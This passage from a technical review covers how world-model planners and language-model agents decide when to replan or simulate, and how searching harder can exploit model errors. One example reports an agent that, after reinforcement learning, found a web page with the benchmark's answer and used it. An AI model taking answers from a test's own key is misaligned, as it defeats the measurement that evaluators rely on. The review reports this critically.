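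In practice, AdaReP calculates the threshold from averages over recent steps and compares the current error with it, so the same error can trigger replanning in one case and not in another. With a sensitivity of 1 and a current error of 0.42, the threshold is 0.55 if recent errors averaged 0.1, and the agent keeps its plan. If they averaged 0.4, the threshold is 0.41 and the agent replans. Averaging over 8 to 16 steps worked well, while averaging over five or fewer made replanning erratic.

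The closer to the hinge a robot pushes a door, the more sensitive the door's angle is to small errors in the robot's position. At 80 cm from the hinge, a movement of 1 cm turns the door by about 0.7°. At 10 cm, the same movement turns it by almost 6°. In the door-opening experiment, AdaReP replanned more often near the hinge and kept its plans for longer further away, which a fixed schedule cannot do.

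### How much planning it saves

On 30 simulated control tasks, AdaReP made 54.5% fewer queries to the world model than replanning at every step, and took 50.3% less time, with nearly the same average score. On seven simulated manipulation tasks that used predicted images, the researchers tuned each of the three rules so that its success rate fell by at most two percentage points. AdaReP needed the fewest queries, 59.2% fewer than replanning at every step with one image-prediction model and 34.9% fewer with another.

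The researchers also tested a real robot arm on two tasks, opening a door and pushing a T-shaped block, with ten trials each. The table gives the number of successes and the average number of model queries per trial.

| Task | Successes, replanning every step | Successes, AdaReP | Queries, replanning every step | Queries, AdaReP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door to 90° | 9 | 9 | 159,000 | 14,000 |
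| Open door to 180° | 6 | 7 | 198,000 | 24,000 |
| Move block | 8 | 8 | 345,000 | 60,000 |
| Rotate block | 6 | 7 | 407,000 | 64,000 |
| Move and rotate block | 5 | 5 | 834,000 | 115,000 |

AdaReP used over 80% fewer queries on every task and succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for replanning at every step. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, 58% to 83% and 54% to 79%, overlap so much that AdaReP may succeed somewhat less often. The robot had unusually good information for detecting errors, because a motion-capture system tracked a few points on the arm and the object.

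### Switching between habit and planning

Prediction errors can also help an agent decide whether to plan at all. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain chooses between habit and planning according to which is less uncertain, so that each controls behaviour where it is likely to be more accurate.

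This theory compares uncertainties, which an agent can estimate from its past errors. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* describes a model that does this, used to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. The planning system records how well it predicted the next state, and the habit system records how well it predicted reward. The model estimates each system's uncertainty from its record and gives more control to the more reliable system. A single unlucky outcome therefore has less influence than a long run of errors.

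*A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg, 2019) used a simpler rule to control a simulated arm with two joints. The arm had up to 30 steps to reach a target. It acted from habit for the first two steps. After that, it acted from habit if its last error in predicting reward was below 1, and used the planning system otherwise. After about 300 attempts, more than 80% of its actions came from habit. When the target moved between attempts, the combined system reached almost as many targets as planning alone, while habit alone did much worse.

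The experiment provides little evidence of how much computation the rule would save. Its planning system was a network that proposed a movement directly from the arm's position and the target, without searching through possible futures. Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg assumed, in order to compare speeds, that a planned action takes three times as long as a habitual one. Labiosa and Hanna criticise earlier switching rules of this kind for ignoring the computation that planning requires.

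The combined system also did worse than planning alone when the target was visible only at the start. With planning alone, the arm stopped an average of 0.4 units away from targets that changed between attempts, inside the target's radius of 0.5. With the combined system, it stopped about 1 unit away. Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg suggest that a better rule would suppress habit when visual input is missing.

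A small error in predicting reward doesn't prove that a habit is good, even in daylight. Suppose a habit always leaves the agent three units short of the target. Once the agent has learned to expect the low reward, its prediction error will be close to zero and it will keep following the habit.

An agent can plan whenever its situation is unfamiliar, instead of waiting for a prediction to fail. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, trained a habit to imitate a planner and recorded which states the agent visited while using it. The agent then used the habit in similar states and the planner elsewhere. Checking for familiarity took about 0.2 milliseconds, running the habit 0.4, and planning 26.

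On one set of simulated control tasks, the agent planned at 18% of steps, ran about four times as fast as an agent that planned at every step, and earned 96% as much return. With sensor noise, sudden pushes and other disturbances, it planned at 45% of steps and earned 95% as much return as the always-planning agent under the same conditions.

State-dependent planning was not always worthwhile. In tasks with simulated muscles, planning at every tenth step regardless of the state succeeded 40% of the time, as often as constant planning. At one setting, the familiarity rule planned at 60% of steps but succeeded only 37% of the time. Goh and colleagues also point out that their agent detects an unfamiliar state only after entering it. Unfamiliarity cannot replace prediction error when a push moves the agent from one familiar state to another, because a stored plan would no longer fit even though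 the new state would not be unfamiliar.

### When the error is misleading or missing

Some prediction errors are irrelevant to the task. *AdaReP* added random noise or blur to the predicted images before comparing them with what the robot saw. The underlying predictions of the robot and objects were still accurate, but the measured error rose and the agent replanned unnecessarily. It kept its success rate but lost much of the saving from replanning less often. A flickering lamp in the camera's view would probably have a similar effect.

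One solution is to replan only when an important prediction fails. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that learned 90 simple video games. After each action, EMPA replanned only if its own position differed from the prediction, or if a dangerous object within three squares was not where the agent had predicted. At the start of a new game, it also spent 15 steps watching how objects moved, because acting without a reliable model would have caused constant errors and replanning.

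An agent that monitors less also misses more changes. In one of these games, the player has to catch butterflies that move at random. Because butterflies are not dangerous, the replanning rule alone would let EMPA keep walking towards the place where it had predicted a butterfly would be, even after the butterfly had flown elsewhere.

The door-opening robot had a similar blind spot. It monitored only the positions of the hinge, the handle and its own pusher, so a person stepping into the door's path would cause no error until the door hit them. AdaReP's theoretical guarantee does not cover such cases, because it assumes the measured error is always at least a fixed fraction of the true mismatch.

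An agent can also miss a better option even when all its predictions are correct. Suppose the robot plans ten steps ahead and heads for a small reward. A larger reward lies 14 steps away, down a side passage that leaves the route at the sixth step. After four steps, a new ten-step plan would reach the larger reward, but a robot that replans only after a prediction error drives past the passage because nothing unexpected has happened. Replanning at regular intervals as well would prevent this, though some of the extra searches would be unnecessary.

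Expected observations can also require a new plan. In the T-maze, both readings of the cue are equally surprising, so neither triggers replanning in a rat that replans only after an unusually surprising observation. If its plan is "cue, then left", it will go left even when the cue points right. An agent that seeks information therefore also has to replan when the information arrives.

### Replanning because the plan looks bad

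An active inference model of human drivers avoids some of these problems with a different trigger. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver that looks six seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, it normally keeps its plan and adds one action to the end. It also calculates how far the plan falls short of its preferences:

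shortfall = best possible log-preference − expected log-preference of the current plan

Both terms are totals over the six seconds. The driver multiplies the shortfall by a constant and adds the result to a running total. When the running total reaches 1, the driver searches for a completely new plan. If each step adds 0.25, for example, the total reaches 1 after four steps, or 0.8 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues call the shortfall "surprise", but say it is not the difference between a predicted and an actual signal. An unexpected movement adds to the total only if it makes the plan look worse, for instance by making a collision more likely, so a flickering lamp would add nothing. A mediocre plan would add to the total even if every prediction came true, so the robot heading for the small reward might replan in time to take the side passage.

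But a large shortfall doesn't mean a better plan exists. In one simulation, an oncoming car drove straight towards the driver, who replanned four times and still crashed. The driver was too uncertain about the other car's path to find a safe way around it.

The running total also delays the driver's reaction. In one run, the driver took 0.6 seconds to notice that the car ahead had begun to brake. The total took another 0.6 seconds to reach 1, and moving a foot to the brake took the last 0.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues wanted these delays because they had tuned the model to match human behaviour.

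Without the trigger, the model replanned at every step and reacted much sooner. When another car turned into its lane at an intersection without stopping, it avoided every collision, while the full model and human drivers often crashed. But when an oncoming car drifted only partly into its lane, the model without the trigger usually crashed, and the full model usually did not. The model without the trigger could not yet predict which side would be safe, so it braked to a complete stop. By the time the other car's path was apparent, it could no longer steer out of the way.

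## When better plans in the model fail in the world

Searching longer or replanning sooner helps an agent only if plans that score better in simulation also work better in reality. They may not, because small prediction errors accumulate over a rollout, because the search picks plans whose predicted scores are too high, or because the score measures something other than success. A more accurate model does not fix this last problem.

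### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A 10-step rollout then has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being free of errors, a 50-step rollout 36%, and a 100-step rollout 13%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles how long a rollout can be with the same chance of being free of errors.

A learned model can do worse than this. After an error, it predicts the next step from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, so one error tends to cause a larger one. Errors can also cluster, as they did when the cart-pole hit a wall. But a planner can tolerate many errors, because it only has to rank plans correctly. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a model trained on five-step rollouts could predict thirty steps ahead and still rank an expert's actions above altered versions of them.

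Training on rollouts teaches the model to continue from its own predictions. With a planner that simulated five steps, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps increased the range over which the model ranked actions reliably from five steps to ten. Training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not increase it further.

### Why a worse model calls for a shorter horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent with little data can do better by looking less far ahead, even with unlimited computation. A *discount factor* γ controls the horizon by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 2.5 for γ = 0.6.

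The proposed explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on how states follow from actions. In a world with ten states and two actions, the number of such policies can grow from 1 to at least 256. When the agent has estimated its model from a few observations, one of these policies may look best only because of chance patterns in the data.

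For an agent that knows the rewards but has to estimate how states change, Jiang and colleagues prove this limit on the loss:

loss ≤ R (γ₀ − γ) / ( (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ) ) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √( log(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here γ₀ is the discount factor used to judge the agent, γ is the one it plans with, and R is the largest reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The term before the plus sign is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches γ₀. The term after it is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ therefore usually lies between 0 and γ₀ and rises as the agent gathers data.

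Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random worlds with ten states each and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with more data but on average stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. Tree search on RockSample used an accurate model but behaved similarly, because a limited number of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of each branch. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and that depth increased as the number of rollouts grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

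Many methods that train a policy in imagination also keep their rollouts short, typically at 1 to 20 steps, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports. One is MBPO, from *When to Trust Your Model*, which predicts with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks. But a short rollout ends with a stored estimate of all later reward, and this estimate can be far too high in states that training never covered. At a discount factor of 0.99, lengthening the rollout from 5 steps to 200 reduces the estimate's weight from 0.95 to 0.13. The 2025 paper therefore lets rollouts run long and stops each one when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead learns how much error accumulates around each state and sets the horizon to match.

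A horizon can also be too short for the task. When Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened a robot arm's rollouts to 30 steps, its success rate rose from 30% to 47%, even without extra computation.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

A high score can come from a good plan or from a mistake in the model, and a planner that searches for high scores will find both. Suppose ordinary plans are worth anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely, and the model scores them correctly. One plan in a thousand is worthless, but the model gives it a score of 5. A planner that takes the best-scoring of 10 random plans gets 0.90 on average, and with 30 plans it gets 0.94. With 1,000 plans it gets only 0.37, because it has probably found a worthless one. Its average predicted score has meanwhile risen from 0.95 to 3.5. (The optimism of planning as inference is a separate fault, which appears even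 when the model is correct.)

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in published world models. They compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are images adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels them. Their main planner used the *cross-entropy method*. It sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. They executed each round's plan in a simulator, without replanning.

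In the Wall task, where the agent must go through a door into another room, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The team tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

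On the Wall task, the model's predicted distance to the goal separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as a coin toss. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but slightly lowered it on two other tasks, since a model can also mispredict unusual combinations of actions within that range.

A common defence is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the score:

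penalised score = average predicted reward − λ × disagreement

The disagreement is the spread of an ensemble's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If three networks predict rewards of 10, 10 and 10 for one plan and 18, 12 and 3 for another, the second plan has the higher average, 11, but a standard deviation of about 6. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the first plan. The exploration bonus that Nuijten and de Vries added to PETS used the same disagreement with the opposite sign.

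On Wall, a penalty of this kind raised success to 61%. It cannot detect an error that all the networks share, and in Wall the training data caused such an error. The recorded images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. After the team corrected the positions and trained the model further, the same search succeeded 82% of the time.

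Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check* that does not require finding the fault. A small network learns from recorded data to estimate the sum of five consecutive actions from the states before and after them. During the search, the network makes the same estimate from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match it. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tasks where they timed it. For planners whose final plans rarely failed on problems they had already solved, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

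Replanning can hide the problem. On Wall, the published settings stop each search after ten rounds and let the agent plan again. Success after the second plan was 88% without the check and 89% with it. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

### Training a model for its planner

A designer can also change the model so that its predictions stay more accurate during search. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) worked with a planner that improves a single plan by small changes, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. This planner is much faster than the cross-entropy method, but it reduced the predicted distance while the real distance stayed large.

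They tried two kinds of extra training. In one, they ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the results. In the other, *adversarial training*, they slightly altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to still predict the recorded outcome. The table gives success rates with replanning.

| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's attempts | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
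|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own attempts covered the situations that the planner reached, but it helped on only one task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the success of adversarial training to smoother predictions, which leave fewer misleading low points where the planner can get stuck. On the other simulated tasks too, the adversarially trained model did about as well as the cross-entropy method or better, in about a tenth of the time.

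They also concluded from the point maze that the cross-entropy method seemed robust to model error. Tian and colleagues likewise found no lost plans in that maze with the same type of model, but their results on Wall show that the method is not robust in general.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

*Objective mismatch* has two meanings in this literature. In the first, designers train a model to predict well but want it to support good decisions. In the second, the planner improves a score, such as the distance to a goal image, but the designer wants the task done.

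Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, compared many versions of a model on a cube-moving task and found that low prediction error had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with planning success. Planning success had a stronger correlation, 0.81, with how accurately a small network could identify the action taken between two successive real observations from the model's representations of them. Training the model to make actions easier to identify in this way raised success from 74% to 84%. In the tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, a predictor 81 times larger predicted better but could not guide the planner any further ahead.

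In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether a planner's poor choices came from its predictions or from the distance measure it used to score them. They executed the candidates from the planner's last round of search and measured how much worse the top-scored candidate was than the best one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 is no better than a random pick. In a maze, one model scored 0.61, which fell to 0.06 when they applied the same distance measure to the real outcomes, so prediction errors caused most of the shortfall. In a block-pushing task, the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with perfect predictions the planner would have chosen poorly among those candidates.

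Distance to the goal is also a misleading measure of progress when the agent must take a detour, as with the rat that stopped behind a barrier of shock squares. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's demonstration, its success rate rose from 30% to 76%, even though the rollouts were still five steps long.

Frequent replanning can worsen the effects of a badly designed score. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes "horizon-reset procrastination", which can occur when the score counts only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. If the agent plans five blocks of actions, executes one and replans, it has five blocks left again, so it can keep postponing its arrival. In the paper's block-pushing tests, the cross-entropy method succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block of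 actions and 90% when it replanned after every five.

Their own planner, LePlanner, is a neural network that proposes a plan, simulates it, and uses the predicted outcome to correct it three times. It learned to reach each goal as quickly as the recorded example had and then stay there, with a penalty for actions unlike the recorded ones. It succeeded 94% of the time when it replanned after every block and 88% when it replanned after five. Each plan took 20 simulated steps, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method.

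### The October 2026 pushing study

In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Josef Chen (2026) directly tested whether more planning at a single decision changes the outcome. The task was to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle, with the pusher also ending in the right place. A small neural network repeatedly updated each plan, reducing the predicted distance to the goal.

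Chen used two related world models in each of eight scenes, giving 16 cases. In each case, the agent first repeated the same ten commands. At the next decision it made 4, 8 or 12 updates to its plan, and at every later decision it made 8. It succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates. No case that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

All the changes came from one of the eight scenes. With one model, going from 4 updates to 8 improved the predicted score from 19.7 to 10.3 (lower is better), but the agent failed a task that it had completed by the 25th command with 4. With the other model, the agent went from success to failure when the updates increased from 8 to 12, while the predicted score improved from 21.7 to 7.5. The study shows that extra planning can turn a success into a failure, but not how often this happens. It also does not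 identify the cause, which could be wrong predictions, a misleading distance measure or the decisions that followed.

Chen also compared four complete planners on 16 other scenes. The times are totals for all 16 scenes, including failures and image processing.

| Planner | Scenes solved | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted cross-entropy method | 2 | 49 seconds |
| Gradient-based planning | 7 | 218 seconds |
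| Chen's small network | 8 | 59 seconds |
| LePlanner | 16 | 5.7 seconds |

LePlanner differs from the others in size, training and objective, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered. The cross-entropy method also had a smaller search budget than in its published version for this task. In a trial on two other scenes, a standard version that replanned every 25 commands solved both, while one that replanned every 5 commands solved neither, despite considering ten times as many plans. Procrastination would produce this pattern, but the two versions also used different numbers of past images.

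### Choosing how much to search

More search often helps. Zhang and Li raised the success rate of a single plan for pushing a block from 12.5% to 67.4% by searching 9,000 candidates instead of 320. In the maze, replanning raised success further, from 77% to 91%. After the larger search, a random candidate from the last round succeeded about as often as the top-scored one, so the search had improved the whole group, even though the best plan in it could no longer be identified by score.

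Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for the smallest adequate search for each pairing of planner and task. They ran the full search and a reduced one on the same practice episodes, and kept the reduced one if it probably lowered the success rate little or not at all. One planner reached a goal with a jointed arm in 100% of test episodes using 3.3% of its usual search, compared with 85% using all of it. Another needed 80% of its usual search on the same task. A third used 27% of its usual search to push a block, and its success rate fell from 95% to 89%. The right amount of search varied too much for one setting to suit every planner. Li and colleagues could find it only by comparing real outcomes, since a longer search nearly always scores better in the model.

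## Language-model agents that can simulate before acting

The planners described above predict images, positions or compact codes. A language-model agent reads observations and writes actions as text, so it can also write down what it expects to happen. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to act as a world model for ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and predict the next few steps from the history so far. The agent then reads the forecast and chooses an action.

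WebDreamer, an agent that uses websites, compares several imagined outcomes:

1. The language model considers several actions, such as clicking one of three links.
2. For each action, it describes the page it expects to see.
3. It rates each imagined page by how much it would help with the task.
4. The agent takes the best-rated action, reads the real page and starts again.

WebDreamer applies receding-horizon control in words, with a horizon of one step. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that it raised the success rate of a GPT-4o web agent from 26% to 37%.

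An agent can also call a separate simulator, such as a copy of the environment, a video generator, or another language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, is a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also describes agents that use a world model only to check an action they have already proposed.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*, need not include predictions of future states. An agent looking for a mug might reason that people usually keep mugs in cabinets, then go to the nearest cabinet. If it also simulated the search, it would predict that the cabinet will be closed and that opening it will reveal a mug. It could then compare these predictions with what it finds.

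### A perfect simulator that rarely helped

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine models that handle both images and text. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating three-dimensional scenes, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An agent could try an action in the simulator and see the result before deciding whether to take it. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so prediction errors can't explain the agents' failures.

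With the simulator available, average success on these tasks fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models and stayed the same for one. Llama-4-Maverick dropped from 35% to 27%, more than the maximum fall of 5% given in the paper's abstract. Average success rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rose from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

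The agents used the simulator in 7% to 99.6% of cases in these tasks, depending on the model. The models used simulation much less when they answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it in under 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one point.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents were poor at choosing when to simulate and at using the results. They report that agents misused about 15% of the rollouts. Some agents repeated actions in a loop or kept replanning without making progress, while others simulated only the option they already favoured. Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, although harder tasks may have prompted more calls. The procedure may also have contributed because, as published, it counts simulated steps towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulated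 a lot had fewer steps left to act.

### Newer models and an opponent

Newer models have since overtaken all nine. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, gave a similar tool to twelve models, most of them newer than those nine. Each model played 119 Chinese chess endgames three times against a strong program, starting from positions where the model could force checkmate. It could simulate up to eight moves on a copy of the board. The copy applied the rules exactly, but the model had to supply both sides' moves.

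Most of these models simulated often, and seven did so in at least 290 of their 357 games. But simulating often did not guarantee winning. Simulations made up 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions and 44% of DeepSeek V3.2's, but Gemini won 22% of its games and DeepSeek won 0.3%. Across all models, about a third of simulations stopped at an illegal move. Where Chai and colleagues could compare a simulation with the game, the opponent's real reply differed from the simulated one 49% of the time.

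The two strongest models seemed to benefit from the simulator. On positions that each had won before, removing it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%. However, when Chai and colleagues also removed the board updates and the commands for inspecting the board, the rates were 41.7% and 38.1%, although losing more help should not have improved play. The percentages are consistent with only about 60 games per model in each condition, so chance could explain much of the difference.

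### Whether the predicted state matters

Simulation might help an agent because the predictions are right, or because writing about each option helps it choose. Chen and Chen separated these explanations in ALFWorld by using a planner like WebDreamer and changing only the note that the model read beside each possible action. They tested it on 1,590 single decisions, for which a conventional planning program had calculated the best action, and then on 134 complete games. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

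| Note beside each action | Best action chosen | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| What would really happen | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| What the agent saw there earlier | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Simulations swapped between actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |

In single decisions, the model's own simulations did not improve its choices. The same was true of the other two models tested, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three did use the notes, since notes giving the true outcomes improved their choices by 8 to 11 points and notes with swapped simulations made their choices worse.

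The simulations were poor at predicting whether an action was possible, which was the fact that mattered most. Llama-3.1-8B described 86% of impossible actions as succeeding. The two larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly those they had already rated last. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read simulations written by Qwen3.8-27B, which contained knowledge it lacked.

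In complete games, simulation helped as much as seeing the true outcomes, even though many of the predictions were wrong. When Qwen3.8-27B went to a new place because its simulation predicted the target object would be there, it found the object only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations helped the model mostly by restating information it already had. Without them, the model had to search a long history for what it had seen at each place, and it more often returned to places it had already visited.

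Simulation added 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but a note that only repeated earlier observations added 6. The 3-point difference corresponds to only four games. For Gemma-4-31B, simulation added 6 points and such a note only 1.5, so reminding may not explain the whole benefit for every model.

Training a model to predict can also improve its actions for reasons other than better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for predicting what it would observe next in ALFWorld. When the game listed the available actions, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. They then repeated the training with real observations from unrelated moments as the correct answers. The model's predictions became much less accurate, but its success rate still rose to 34.6%. Even random rewards raised it to 30.4%.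 After each kind of training, the model compared more alternatives and got stuck in fewer loops.

Predicting the size of an action's effect is especially difficult. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test that uses simulated societies, most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all models estimated its size less accurately than if they had assumed no effect.

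### Learning when to simulate

An agent could gain a lot by simulating only when it helps. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) tested a model on spatial questions about images, with a simulator that generated views from other positions. The imagined views helped in 14% of cases, and in 54% the model was right without them. On one set of questions, the model answered 62.0% correctly without simulation and 66.6% when it always simulated. Choosing perfectly when to simulate would have raised its accuracy to 75.3%.

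In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filter predictions after the simulation, showing the agent only those whose words had a high enough average probability under the world model. In *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026), a model that learned both when to call a video simulator and when to reject its output did better than one that always simulated. For ordinary reasoning, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) trained models with a reward based on the value of computation.

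In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SR²AM to decide at every turn whether to plan. Its written reasoning has three parts. The *configurator* decides whether to make a plan, continue the current one or act without one. The *simulative planner* writes a sequence of actions and the state it expects after each. The *actor* works out the details and calls a search engine, a web browser or a Python program.

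To create training examples for a model with 30 billion parameters, Deng and colleagues collected successful solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They had a language model mark where planning was necessary and add a plan with predicted states. They trained the smaller model to imitate 10,787 of these examples, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward for correct answers.

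SR²AM averaged 71.3% on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. It used 5,518 reasoning tokens per problem, 25.8% to 95.3% fewer than comparable agents of similar size. The 95.3% figure comes from a comparison with a single agent that used almost 117,000 tokens. The most accurate competitor, MiroThinker, scored 74.2% with about twice as many tokens.

The configurator probably accounts for little of this saving. Deng and colleagues' starting model, given the same tools, already used only 5,410 tokens, although it scored 53.1%. They also removed parts of the training examples to find out what each contributed, and tested the resulting models on a smaller sample before reinforcement learning.

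| Training examples | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Plans without the state–action structure | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| No option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| No free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning, without added plans | 3,844 | 65.3% |

Letting the agent skip planning reduced token use by about 10%. But imitating DeepSeek's original reasoning used even fewer tokens and was almost as accurate. Structured plans with predicted states improved accuracy by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 990 runs. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often the predicted states were correct.

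The structured plans had a clearer advantage in a separate comparison. Using an earlier version of the method, Deng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples either with or without this structure, with both sets based on the same larger model. Accuracy was 1.2 to 3.5 points higher with the structured examples.

Reinforcement learning made the 30-billion-parameter model's plans 22.8% longer on average, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only two percentage points, to about 86%. Even with longer plans, only 15% of SR²AM's turns had a plan of two or more steps. The meta-policy that Labiosa and Hanna trained, by contrast, learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

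In one of the paper's examples, a longer plan succeeded for the wrong reason. The model had to say how many non-native crocodiles people had found in Florida from 2000 to 2020. Before reinforcement learning, it counted seven in a government database and gave that answer. Afterwards, it also counted seven but planned a further check for other species. That check led it to a web page with the benchmark's own answer, six, so it answered six.

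### Looking for simulation inside the network

A written simulation does not show how the model reached its decision, and a model might simulate a future without writing about it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes three claims: that the network contains information about a possible future, that it produced this information by working through that future, and that the information influences its choice. Each claim needs its own evidence. To test whether the network works through a future, a researcher could vary how much search a problem requires and look for matching changes in the network's activity. To test for influence, the researcher could alter the represented future and see whether the choice changes as expected.

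Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry supports the first and third claims for the model's own text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model activated its representation of a possible final word, "rabbit", before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This shows that the model planned what it would write, but not that it can simulate how an action would change the world.

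Sion looked for information about rejected actions in the internal activity of Gemma-4-31B. The model read the rules of a small maze and chose between two paths. Sion then trained a *probe*, a small decoder, to use the network's activity just before it answered to identify a state on the path it didn't choose. The mazes came in pairs that differed along that path. The probe was right about both mazes in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice.

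A later probe reached about 69% on development data, but the task was flawed because only two states were possible at that depth, so identifying the one on the chosen path revealed the other. A method using elimination reached 82%.

Sion therefore built pairs of mazes in which the chosen path stayed the same and only the continuation of the rejected path changed. In the version that best ruled out such shortcuts, the probe identified the rejected path's continuation 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. It identified the chosen path's continuation 76% of the time, so it could read some information about the future. A different probe might still find the rejected path, but that would support only the first claim, because the network could have encoded the maze's rules as it read them without working through the path.
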